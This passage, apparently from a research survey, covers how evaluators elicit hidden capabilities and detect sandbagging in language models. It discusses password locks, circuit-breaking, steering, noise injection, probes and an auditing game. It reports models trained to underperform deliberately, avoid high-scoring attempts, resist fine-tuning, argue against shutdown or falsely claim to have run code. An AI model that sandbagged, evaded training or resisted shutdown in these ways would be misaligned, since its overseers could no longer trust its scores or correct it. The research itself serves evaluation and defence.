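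Developers often run reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If this training reaches its optimum, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An answer that starts out 1,000 times rarer than the usual one overtakes it once its reward is higher by more than 6.9β, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. The test score may therefore jump even though the model could already produce the answer before the training.

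Where Li and Liu draw the line depends on the budget. Someone who makes ten attempts is unlikely to find an answer that appears once in 10,000, but could reach it with a million attempts and a way to recognise a success. Li and Liu offer their concept as an aid to diagnosis and give no single way to measure it.

### Training a random fraction of the parameters

Another approach is to make training weak and see which models still learn. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Most of the capability was probably in the model already, because so few parameters can't hold much new material.

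Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test for hidden behaviours. They train a random fraction p of the trainable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour, usually for 100 steps. Another language model then scores how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour on new prompts. The recovery ratio is

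R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all of them)

If partial training gives a score of 40 and full training gives 80, the ratio is 0.5. This ratio means little on its own, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. Kane and colleagues therefore repeat the test on control models believed to lack the behaviour, or on control behaviours the model is believed to lack.

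Kane and colleagues first built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. One ignored obvious dangers to the user, and another argued against being shut down. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from their controls. After the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, each model showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control did. When they tried all five behaviours on all five models without the controls, the method identified the right behaviour for four of them. It failed for the model that left long tasks unfinished, and none of the five models learned that behaviour well. The researchers suspect that the format was the cause, since this behaviour involved lists of items while the others involved prose.

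The method also distinguished seven models from AuditBench, a collection built by other researchers, from the ordinary model Qwen3-14B. The training examples were only related to each hidden behaviour, which is closer to a real audit. But Kane and colleagues had screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that showed their behaviour clearly when triggered, so the result doesn't cover models with subtler behaviour.

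The next experiments tested behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Google's Gemma3-27b-it sometimes expresses apparent distress in long conversations. Training 15–25% of the parameters recovered this behaviour in Gemma but not in two control models. In a separate comparison with control behaviours, 5% was enough. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code. With 5% of the parameters trained, its recovery ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Those two may also be harder to instil because developers train models against them, so part of the difference may be unrelated to what was hidden.

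The method depends on training the right fraction of the model's parameters. If the fraction is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, the controls learn the behaviour as well as the models that were hiding it. The best range was 3–10% for most of the five models that Kane and colleagues built, but 10–50% for the one that left tasks unfinished. They did not establish how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The auditor also needs to guess the behaviour well enough to write examples of it.

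These experiments test tendencies, which is their main limitation for estimating what a restricted system could do. Every model involved was able to leave a task unfinished or recommend drugs, and the experiments measured how readily it would. The method might help show whether a refusal is shallow, but its ability to distinguish a hidden hacking skill from a missing one is still untested.

### Defining latent capability by nearness

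Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, needed a definition of latent capability for a different purpose. They study models that avoid high-scoring attempts during reinforcement learning so that the training can't reinforce them, and they had to distinguish such a model from one that simply can't do the task. They count a capability as latent if either of two conditions holds:

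- The model has a reasonable chance of succeeding when the prompt is changed to one with a similar meaning.
- A nearby model, whose weights differ by less than some distance δ, has a reasonable chance of succeeding on the original prompts.

Jang and colleagues call these "possible heuristics" and invite improvements. They give no general value for δ, and with a large enough δ every capability counts as latent. Distance is also a poor measure of effort, because a nearby set of weights may be hard to find without the right training examples. The first condition has a similar problem, since a password-locked model may need only one extra string, but a prompt with a random password is not obviously similar in meaning to one without.

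*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures nearness by the length of the shortest program that gets a given score on a task when it can use the model. The program includes any prompt, training examples or new weights it needs, so the measure puts all three on one scale. In tests on mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Models straight from pre-training could often do as well, but only with programs of megabytes or even gigabytes.

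Nobody can calculate the exact length of the shortest program that works. Any working program gives an upper limit on that length, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also don't count the work of finding the program. For example, a random 20-character password is only 20 bytes long, but nobody could find it by guessing. They see no principled cut-off below which a change counts as superficial, so they report how performance varies with length.

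### A subject the model never saw

Suppose a developer removes every trace of a subject from a model's training data. The subject consists of 500 arbitrary facts, and the model can only guess each one from about 1,000 equally likely options. After an hour of fine-tuning, it gets all 500 right.

Each fact requires about 10 bits, so by the formula for separate concepts the excess approaches 5,000 bits. The excess per example would rise until the model had trained on about 900 examples, which is the pattern expected when training teaches a capability. A control model that had also never seen the subject would presumably learn just as fast, so comparing learning speeds would show no hidden capability. Li and Liu's test also indicates teaching for any task that needs several of the facts at once. The chance of guessing ten of them correctly is one in 10³⁰, too low for any feasible number of attempts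 to overcome.

A test based on nearness suggests the opposite conclusion. The facts fit into about 625 bytes, far less than the 151 kilobytes above, and an hour of training may change the weights only slightly. With a large δ, Jang and colleagues' definition would count the capability as latent even though the model had none of the facts.

In practice, an evaluator needs to know who has the facts used in the training. If they are in a public textbook, a thief with the weights can repeat the hour of training, and a user with only a chat window may be able to paste the relevant pages into the prompt. The evaluator should then count the capability as within reach of both, whether the training is said to have revealed it or taught it. If only a few laboratories have the facts, the same test result is weak evidence of what most attackers could do. Training an older, weaker model on the same material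 would help to show what the newer model contributes. If both then answer the questions equally well but only the newer one can use the answers to plan an attack, the difference lies in general reasoning, which the filter never removed.

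## Experiments that hide a known capability and try to recover it

If fine-tuning barely raises a restricted model's score, the model may lack the capability, or the method may have been too weak to bring it out. Evaluators can't tell which is true of an ordinary model, so researchers test elicitation methods on models in which they have hidden a capability themselves.

Most of these experiments follow the same design. Researchers train or instruct a model to underperform and keep a password, or some other way of restoring its full performance, to show that the capability is still there. Then they try to recover the capability without the password, and often report the result as a share of the gap:

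share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked and 80% with the password, a method that raises its locked score to 65% has recovered 75% of the gap. This share can slightly exceed 100% because scores vary by chance and some methods also teach the model a little.

Researchers can hide a capability in several ways, and a method that recovers it from one kind of model may fail on another. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 underperforming models of four kinds, all based on three small open models. The first kind is only prompted to answer badly. The second learned to underperform through supervised fine-tuning, and the third through reinforcement learning. In the fourth, extra training pushes the model's internal signals in a different direction whenever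 the password is absent.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the password lock in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. In their programming experiment, they trained Deepseek 7B to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of the much smaller Pythia-1B. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In 80% of the training examples with poor answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond only to the right one.

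They built similar models for solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned each locked model on correct answers without the password. On the tasks with long answers, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, as it was in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the training must have revealed an existing skill and would have a small excess description length.

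Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Explaining mistakes in code was also an exception, because training on reference explanations left the model well short of its performance with the password. This was probably because the researchers had used reinforcement learning to improve the hidden skill beyond the level of those references. Training on explanations from their strongest model instead nearly closed the gap.

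Recovery also spread from one subject to others. After fine-tuning on 512 examples from a single area of mathematics, the model recovered just as well in the other areas. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, training on either helped to unlock the other. On multiple-choice questions, the spread varied by subject. Most of these results held even when each subject had its own password. An evaluator might therefore unlock a dangerous subject by training on a harmless one, provided the same kind of lock covers both.

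When Greenblatt and colleagues left a subject out of the lock training, the model still underperformed on that subject, and examples from it unlocked the model no faster than usual.

### When good examples are scarce

An evaluator may have no correct examples, particularly if the model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people who would write them. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model. The locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below what they could do with the password, and more examples of the same quality did not close the gap. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its examples, so a model trained on flawed answers tends to pick up some of the flaws. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic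 fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

An evaluator who can recognise a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning instead. In one simple version, expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems, a program selected the best 64 attempts, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those, repeating the process 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes in code if the locked model already succeeded often enough. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at such problems, and failed completely when the locked model produced random text.

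A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will produce about six good solutions in a round of 640, which is enough for it to start improving. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, about 15 rounds out of 16 will contain no good solution, and in those rounds the program will pick 64 wrong ones at random.

Fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning can make up for each other's weaknesses. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, a model of intermediate ability, and then switched to reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning made good attempts common enough to be found by reinforcement learning, which could then improve on the examples. The combination often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The researchers found that the fine-tuning should stop earlier than the model's accuracy would suggest, perhaps because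 longer imitation makes its attempts less varied.

### Whether the model can tell training from use

Training only helps an evaluator if its effects carry over to the test. In a post about the password experiments, Roger and Greenblatt explain that a model that sandbags on purpose might prevent this if it can recognise training prompts, by answering those well and continuing to underperform elsewhere. A model that can't tell whether a prompt belongs to training can't safely give a poor answer, because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct answer wherever the model had made it low.

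Suppose an evaluator trains a model on hacking exercises from a textbook and then tests it on exercises written by security experts. A model that can tell the two sources apart could improve only on the textbook exercises, and the evaluator might conclude that the model had no more skill to reveal. Drawing the training and test exercises at random from one pool would prevent the model from using the source to tell them apart. The model couldn't memorise the training exercises and underperform on all others, because training on some exercises usually changes how a model responds to similar ones.

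A sandbagging model could also resist reinforcement learning by avoiding high-scoring attempts. Jang and colleagues trained models to do this, and some succeeded, but supervised fine-tuning on good examples still recovered the capability.

The password-locked models had no strategy of this kind, and nothing in the experiments was trying to control what they learned. Roger and Greenblatt warn that the spread of recovery between subjects may therefore be too optimistic. They propose a stricter test in which an opposing team may retrain the model at intervals during reinforcement learning, as long as the model still does realistically well on the current training data.

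### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Fine-tuning requires examples and changes the model's weights, so researchers have looked for alternatives. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on models with hidden capabilities, using multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. According to Le and colleagues' summary, steering failed, while prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden capabilities, though only fine-tuning did so on the programming tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

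Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Each layer of the model represents the text as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average the activations separately over cases where the model answers well and cases where it underperforms. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and steering usually adds some amount of that direction to the activations.

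Le and colleagues instead set the activations to a fixed position along the direction, which they call reference-grafting. Let h be the activations, v the direction (scaled to length 1) and t the average position along v when the model answers honestly. The change is

h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

The term (h · v)v is the part of the activations that lies along v. The formula replaces this part with the honest value. A search looks for up to five layers where this replacement brings the locked model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones. In one eight-billion-parameter model, grafting at the chosen layers recovered the whole gap, but grafting at every candidate layer recovered only 45% of it.

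Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. Moving the activations along a random direction recovered almost nothing.

The way accuracy responds to steering helps to explain why earlier attempts failed. In one small model, the position along v was −28 when the model was locked and +68 with the password. As Le and colleagues moved the position upwards, accuracy stayed low, rose sharply about 61% of the way (at roughly +31) and then levelled off. Adding too little of the direction therefore achieves almost nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that steering doesn't work. Setting the position to zero, another common technique, was unreliable, recovering 101% of the gap in one model and 6% in another.

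Le and colleagues also tried grafting on password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two of them, but only 44% in a third. The disagreement about steering on multiple-choice questions therefore comes largely from how the researchers steered rather than which models they used.

The results on programming are less decisive. Grafting recovered 92–105% of the gap in three models that specialise in code, but 39% in a general model. It also made the general model noticeably worse at programming when the password was present. Le and colleagues built these locks themselves, and setting the position to zero opened some of them almost as well as grafting did, so the locks may have been easier to open than those in *The Elicitation Game*.

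Grafting also needs an honest reference, which the password experiments got by running the model with the password. Two to five pairs of honest and underperforming answers were enough, and they could cover a harmless subject, since a direction found with school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But the reference has to come from a model restricted in the same way, because a direction from a prompted model recovered about 0% of the gap in a fine-tuned one. When Le and colleagues tried to find the direction without the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap. A developer could often get a good reference by running its model with and without the restriction, but a developer able to do that could simply test the unrestricted model.

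Adding random noise to the weights is a cruder method. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that noise might disrupt a model's underperformance before it destroys the underlying skill. With noise, they restored the full performance of Mistral Large, which had underperformed on mathematics questions after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. Noise also raised the score of one password-locked model fivefold. But Le and colleagues recovered at most 3% of the gap when they added noise to their own eleven models. The last two results may be compatible, because a very low score can rise fivefold and still leave most of the gap.

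### A lock that reroutes the model's signals

*The Elicitation Game* also introduced a harder lock, which adds circuit-breaking to an ordinary password lock. Circuit-breaking trains the model to reroute its internal signals whenever the password is absent. In Le and colleagues' version, the password still restored nearly full accuracy, so the capability was intact, but grafting made the model slightly worse (−11% of the gap) and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. They attribute this to the model rerouting its signals each time it runs, which undoes any fixed change made at an earlier layer.

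Le and colleagues tested grafting on Hofstätter and colleagues' released version, and the result depended on how they scored it. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and only 35% of the gap counted as genuine recovery. The lower figure is more relevant because a person trying to misuse the model would need usable text.

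### Changing individual attention heads

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied attention heads, the components of a model that gather information from earlier in the text. A large model has thousands of them. The researchers recorded each head's output on 400 questions, once with a prompt that asked for correct answers and once with a prompt that encouraged wrong ones. They linked the heads whose outputs varied together and sorted them into groups. In all four models, heads had fewer links within their own group when the model was underperforming.

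They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. In Mistral-24B, this raised accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 24% to 53%, while switching off the same number of random heads gave about 22%. They also trained a small adjustment to each selected head on four correct examples. Mistral-24B then reached 71%, compared with 68% when they fine-tuned the whole model on the same number of examples. For Qwen3-32B, the adjustment averaged 70% and fine-tuning 64%, with standard deviations over five runs of about one point and 19 points.

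In those experiments, only a prompt held the models back. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models from *The Elicitation Game* that had been trained to underperform. To find the relevant heads without using the password, they prefilled the model's answer, starting it with a phrase that commits the model to answering correctly. This partly overcame the lock and gave them a rough honest reference. The table shows accuracy for a base Mistral model and a version trained further to follow instructions.

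| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Prefilled answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Trained adjustment to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

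Fine-tuning did badly on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the earlier results. A likely reason is that it used too few training examples. Niyigaba and colleagues drew their examples from the general-knowledge test and used only four in their main experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions.

The adjustment beat fine-tuning on three of the four models, but on the password-locked ones it did no better than putting five solved examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Its clearest advantage was on the instruction-trained circuit-broken model. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their password locks are a poor test of prompting methods because they made no special effort to make them resist jailbreaks, and the same may be true of the locks used here.

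Le and colleagues show that an evaluator with a good honest reference can match fine-tuning without changing the weights, as long as the lock is fixed. Niyigaba and colleagues show that a rough reference, found without the password, can be enough to choose where to intervene, but they compare their method with a weak form of fine-tuning. Neither result gives an evaluator who has plenty of correct examples a strong reason to stop fine-tuning.

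### Whether artificial locks are too easy to open

Researchers usually add these locks with a short final period of training. Underperformance that develops during a model's ordinary training might be harder to remove. Tice and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning only slightly changes a model's existing mechanisms, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would also undo more deeply embedded underperformance.

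Some results suggest that the locks are fragile. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few of the weak model's own poor answers, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Poor answers can hardly teach a model to give good ones, so the training must have weakened the lock. The effect was too small to explain their main results. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* reports that, in its experiments, fine-tuning on any data, even unrelated data, could weaken locks built without special protection.

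Greenblatt and colleagues tested the objection with very small models that learned to apply simple functions to lists of digits. Some models learned the task before receiving the lock, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the number was still small. This suggests that ordinary experiments exaggerate how easy unlocking is, but perhaps not by much. The models had 18 million parameters and the task was artificial, so the factor of two to four may not hold for large models.

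In a second reply, Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning, without a password, to train a model to underperform when it saw signs of an evaluation. Grafting closed 99% of the resulting performance gap. But when they trained models to underperform in free-form writing rather than on multiple-choice questions, in three of four cases no graft worked while keeping the text fluent.

Roger and Greenblatt see reasons why real sandbagging could be harder or easier to remove than the locks in their experiments. Their locked models had already trained on good answers, so they could readily produce them once unlocked. A sandbagging model might have to work out how to do the task well, which could be harder to elicit through training. But more capable models generally learn from fewer examples. On balance, they thought 100 ideal examples would probably close 95% of the gap for a task as narrow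 as their mathematics problems. This estimate is a judgement about future models, and an evaluator may not have 100 ideal examples.

Lock training can also damage a model in ways that distort the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. The models' conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. Retraining them with a gentler method repaired much of the damage. The models that recovered most were also those whose hidden rule became easier to find with one common tool for reading internal activity. Damage can make a method for uncovering hidden behavior look worse than it is, and obvious traces of the training can make it look better. These models had hidden rules and habits rather than hidden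 skills, so it is unknown how much this affects elicitation experiments.

A more practical reply is to build stronger locks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model that looks for security flaws in code under a weaker supervisor, Qwen3-8B. The model learned to report the flaws its supervisor would notice and omit the rest. Before this training, it could find about 71% of the hard flaws in the test set, compared with 8% for the supervisor. Its private reasoning often still mentions a flaw that its answer omits, which shows that the capability remains without the need for a password.

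The researchers strengthened the lock by training the model against repeated questioning by the supervisor, then added training meant to stop later fine-tuning from removing the behaviour. The finished model resisted prompting and partly resisted training. It even resisted fine-tuning on unrelated answers in the style of a pirate, an attack that had worked on earlier models and that it had not been trained to resist. Training on the supervisor's answers to the hard problems is a stronger attack, and the researchers tried only two steps of it. They do not claim that the lock would survive new or more intensive attacks.

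The fragility of the locks matters less for restrictions that developers choose. Developers usually add refusal training late as well, so a fine-tuned lock may resemble a refusal more than it resembles sandbagging that a model has developed by itself. The exception is a developer that wants to deceive its evaluators. Greenblatt and colleagues did not model that case, but they mention that such a developer might build a model that sabotages itself when fine-tuned. Roger and Greenblatt add that a company trying to hide a capability could probably rig the fine-tuning test itself.

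## Experiments on detecting that a model is holding back

An evaluator can recover a capability without learning whether the model was hiding it. If fine-tuning raises a score by 10 points, the model may have been holding back, or it may only have needed practice with the answer format. An evaluator estimating what the model could do can use the higher score in either case. The cause matters more to a regulator deciding whether a developer cheated, or to a developer deciding whether to trust the model's other test results.

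Recovery fails only if it leaves a model below its best, but detection can fail either by missing a model that is holding back or by flagging an honest one. When few models hold back, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose one model in 100 holds back, and a detector catches 90% of those models but also flags 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, it will flag nine that are holding back and 99 that are honest, so 11 out of every 12 flags will be wrong.

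### The auditing game

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic reported a game they had used to test detection. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were holding back and on which tasks, without knowing how the red team had trained them. A referee enforced the rules.

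The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking exercises, difficult science questions, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. A model counted as holding back only if its password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points. The three honest models were not allowed to score more than five points below the models the red team started from, because a larger drop might have meant they were hiding a capability. Some models were also trained to have harmless habits, so that the blue team couldn't win just by noticing signs of fine-tuning.

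For comparison, the blue team had a small model it knew to be honest, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team was not allowed to compare the five models with one another, since a real evaluator may have only one. To win, it had to assign a probability of holding back of at least 90% to every model that was doing so and no more than 50% to every honest model. The referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

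The blue team had 40 person-hours in a practice game with simpler models. It caught one of the two models that were holding back, was moderately suspicious of the other, and made no false accusations. The final game was harder. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had 80 more, in which it could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations from a stronger model.

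| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability that it was holding back, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives and repeated answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Held back on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Held back only on hacking, and had Baobab's habits | 93% | 49% |
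| Yew | Honest: the comparison model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team was right only about Oak, and it declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its verdict on Oak rested partly on a mistake. It was 92% confident that Oak was holding back on reasoning puzzles, which Oak was not, and only 75% confident that Oak was holding back on hacking. With training, the blue team was right about Cedar and Maple but wrongly cleared Oak. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

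Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its probabilities, since the rules rewarded confident accusations. One blue team and ten models, counting the practice game, are too few to estimate any method's error rate, so the game is more useful for showing how each method went wrong.

### Transcripts and prompts

The blue team read transcripts by hand and with automated tools, looking for mistakes that seemed deliberate. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar, whose wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model. Oak repeatedly failed to use its tools properly in the hacking exercises, but the honest comparison model sometimes did too.

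The same reading produced many false alarms. One automated reviewer found Baobab's score of 49.9% on science questions suspicious partly because it was so close to 50%. The blue team distrusted Yew for repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of the comparison model, but the blue team expected all five models to be more capable than that model, and so mistook ordinary weakness for pretence.

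Prompting did no better. The blue team tried solved examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for unusually large gains. Cedar gained less than some honest models. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the comparison model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal. The blue team correctly suspected Oak after its hacking score rose eight points, but had no principled way to tell that rise from the harmless ones.

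### Probes

The blue team also trained probes, which read a model's internal activity, to recognise deception. It told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and trained the probe to tell the honest cases from the dishonest ones. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks. Later analysis found that the scores fell when the password was present, which suggests the probe was responding to the underperformance. This was arguably the best evidence of the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust it enough to act on it.

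The blue team had some reason to be cautious about its probes. Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak. Maple looked deceptive only because the team's baseline was a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger, more varied set. The team also tested one probe by asking Oak to underperform, and discarded the probe when the deception score did not rise.

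A probe may also learn to recognise fine-tuning in general, which would leave it unable to distinguish a restricted model from any other customised one. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, found that probes trained to distinguish an underperforming model from its original also flagged 99% of the examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models.

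After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried probes trained specifically on underperformance, which would have been about as useful as the deception probes. They also used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Features related to errors and hedging were prominent in Cedar and Oak. But the red team had made both from an ordinary model, and that model's most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, even though it refused nothing. A blue team might well have mistaken this for evidence that the ordinary model was holding back.

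### Training on one demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team trained a model on a single correct solution to a task, repeated many times, and kept the version that scored best on that task. This raised Cedar's score above its password score on every task the blue team tried. The blue team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on hacking, but when Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

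Honest models also improved. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points, which is why the blue team kept accusing it. The comparison model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, but the opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

The blue team hoped that gains spreading to other tasks would be a better sign of a hidden capability. After one demonstration on a science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on hacking and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. But the honest comparison model gained as much on reasoning puzzles from a programming demonstration as from a reasoning one. Oak gained nothing on hacking from demonstrations in other subjects, which helped persuade the blue team that it was honest. An honest model can therefore show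 gains that spread, and a model that is holding back may not, particularly if it holds back on only one subject.

The size of the gain can also mislead. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from training came from something else. Training may have taught Oak something new, or brought out skill that the password did not. Keeping the version that scored best on the test also inflates the gain a little, because the best score is partly due to chance.

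### Noise injection

Noise injection adds small random changes to a model's weights and doesn't require correct examples. If a model isn't holding back, these changes almost always make it worse or leave it much the same, because long training has already tuned its weights for good performance. A model that is holding back may improve, because the noise can disrupt whatever is suppressing its performance.

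Tice and colleagues tried about 100 strengths of noise with five sets of random numbers. They measured the result with an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

Honest models had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, while underperforming models had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3. The honest models' ratios can exceed 1 because the best of several hundred slightly varying scores will usually beat a single score. A simple program that classified models by this ratio alone was right 96% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

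In the most realistic case, Mistral Large solved 20 of 30 mathematics problems without noise, while two noisy versions each solved all 30. The original model's reasoning often included a plan to answer wrongly because a high score would prevent its deployment. This incentive never appeared in the reasoning of the two noisy versions.

Some of the other cases were easier to detect than they look. The ratio of 10.3 came from a test of school science questions, most of which have four options. Since no score can exceed 100%, the model's score without noise must have been below 10%, far worse than guessing, so an evaluator would have noticed a problem before adding any noise.

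Taylor and colleagues tried noise after their game, and it worked much less well than it had on models that were only prompted to underperform, where the ratio was typically about 2. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were holding back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.08, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Noise often raised the scores of the unlocked models too.

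Niyigaba and colleagues found a similar contrast in November 2026. Among models held back only by a prompt, noise raised the average score on general-knowledge questions from 27% to 56% for Qwen3-32B and from 24% to 33% for Mistral-24B. The average for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 17% to 41%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 47% to 46%. With noise, two password-locked models stayed at about 16% and two circuit-broken models stayed at almost zero.

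These averages probably understate how well noise works as a detector, because detection requires only one noisy version of the model to improve. Still, the method seems to depend on noise disrupting the underperformance more easily than the skill. This is plausible when a prompt causes the underperformance, but less so when training has built it into the weights. Tice and colleagues also expect noise to work less well on harder tasks, where the skill itself may be fragile. A large rise in performance is good evidence that something was suppressing it, but finding no rise is only weak evidence against suppression.

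### Scores below chance

A multiple-choice score can be evidence that a model is holding back, even if testers don't modify the model. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 10 right. A model that guessed at random would get 25 right on average, and the probability of it getting 10 or fewer is about one in 7,300. A model that scores 10 therefore almost certainly has some information about the right answers and is using it to avoid them.

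Before drawing that conclusion, the evaluator has to rule out more ordinary explanations. If the model refused 60 of the questions and guessed on the other 40, it would get 10 right on average, which is chance performance on the questions it answered. The answer key could be wrong, or the questions could include plausible wrong answers that mislead a model that isn't holding back but lacks the knowledge. A model that always picks the same letter could also score low if that letter is rarely correct.

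A score below chance also gives a rough estimate of the hidden skill. If the model knows k of the 100 answers, deliberately gets all of those wrong, and guesses the rest, it gets (100 − k) × 0.25 right on average. A score of 10 then implies k = 60, so an honest attempt would score about 70, from the 60 answers it knows and 10 correct guesses.

This estimate can be much too high, because a model can avoid the right answer by picking an unlikely one, even when it can't identify the right one. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, asked small models to pick the least likely of ten options. Qwen-2.5-7B got only 2.4% of economics questions right. The same calculation would put its honest score at about 78%, but it scored 55% when asked for the right answer.

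Cacioli took the idea of looking for scores below chance from clinical tests for patients who fake an impairment. Such scores are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests. Cacioli told three small models to perform like a much weaker model on 500 questions in each of four subjects, and none of the 12 scores fell below the 10% expected from guessing. Two models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse mainly by favouring certain answer letters.

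Larger models with more pointed instructions can score well below chance. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.3-70B got only 6.5% of school science questions right when the prompt gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. Testing for below-chance scores therefore catches a model that tries to get everything wrong, but a model that aims for a weaker model's score need not fall below chance.

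A model's preference for certain answer letters may be a sign that it is holding back. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options so that the same answers appeared under different letters. Llama-3-8B still chose E about half the time. It answered 72% of questions correctly when the correct answer was E and 4% when it was A. Evaluators can check for this pattern without access to the weights, but Cacioli found it in only one model and did not measure how often it appears in models that are not holding back.

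### Scores that do not fit the model's other results

A score above chance can still be suspicious if the model fails easy questions and passes hard ones. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from human testing, makes this precise. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

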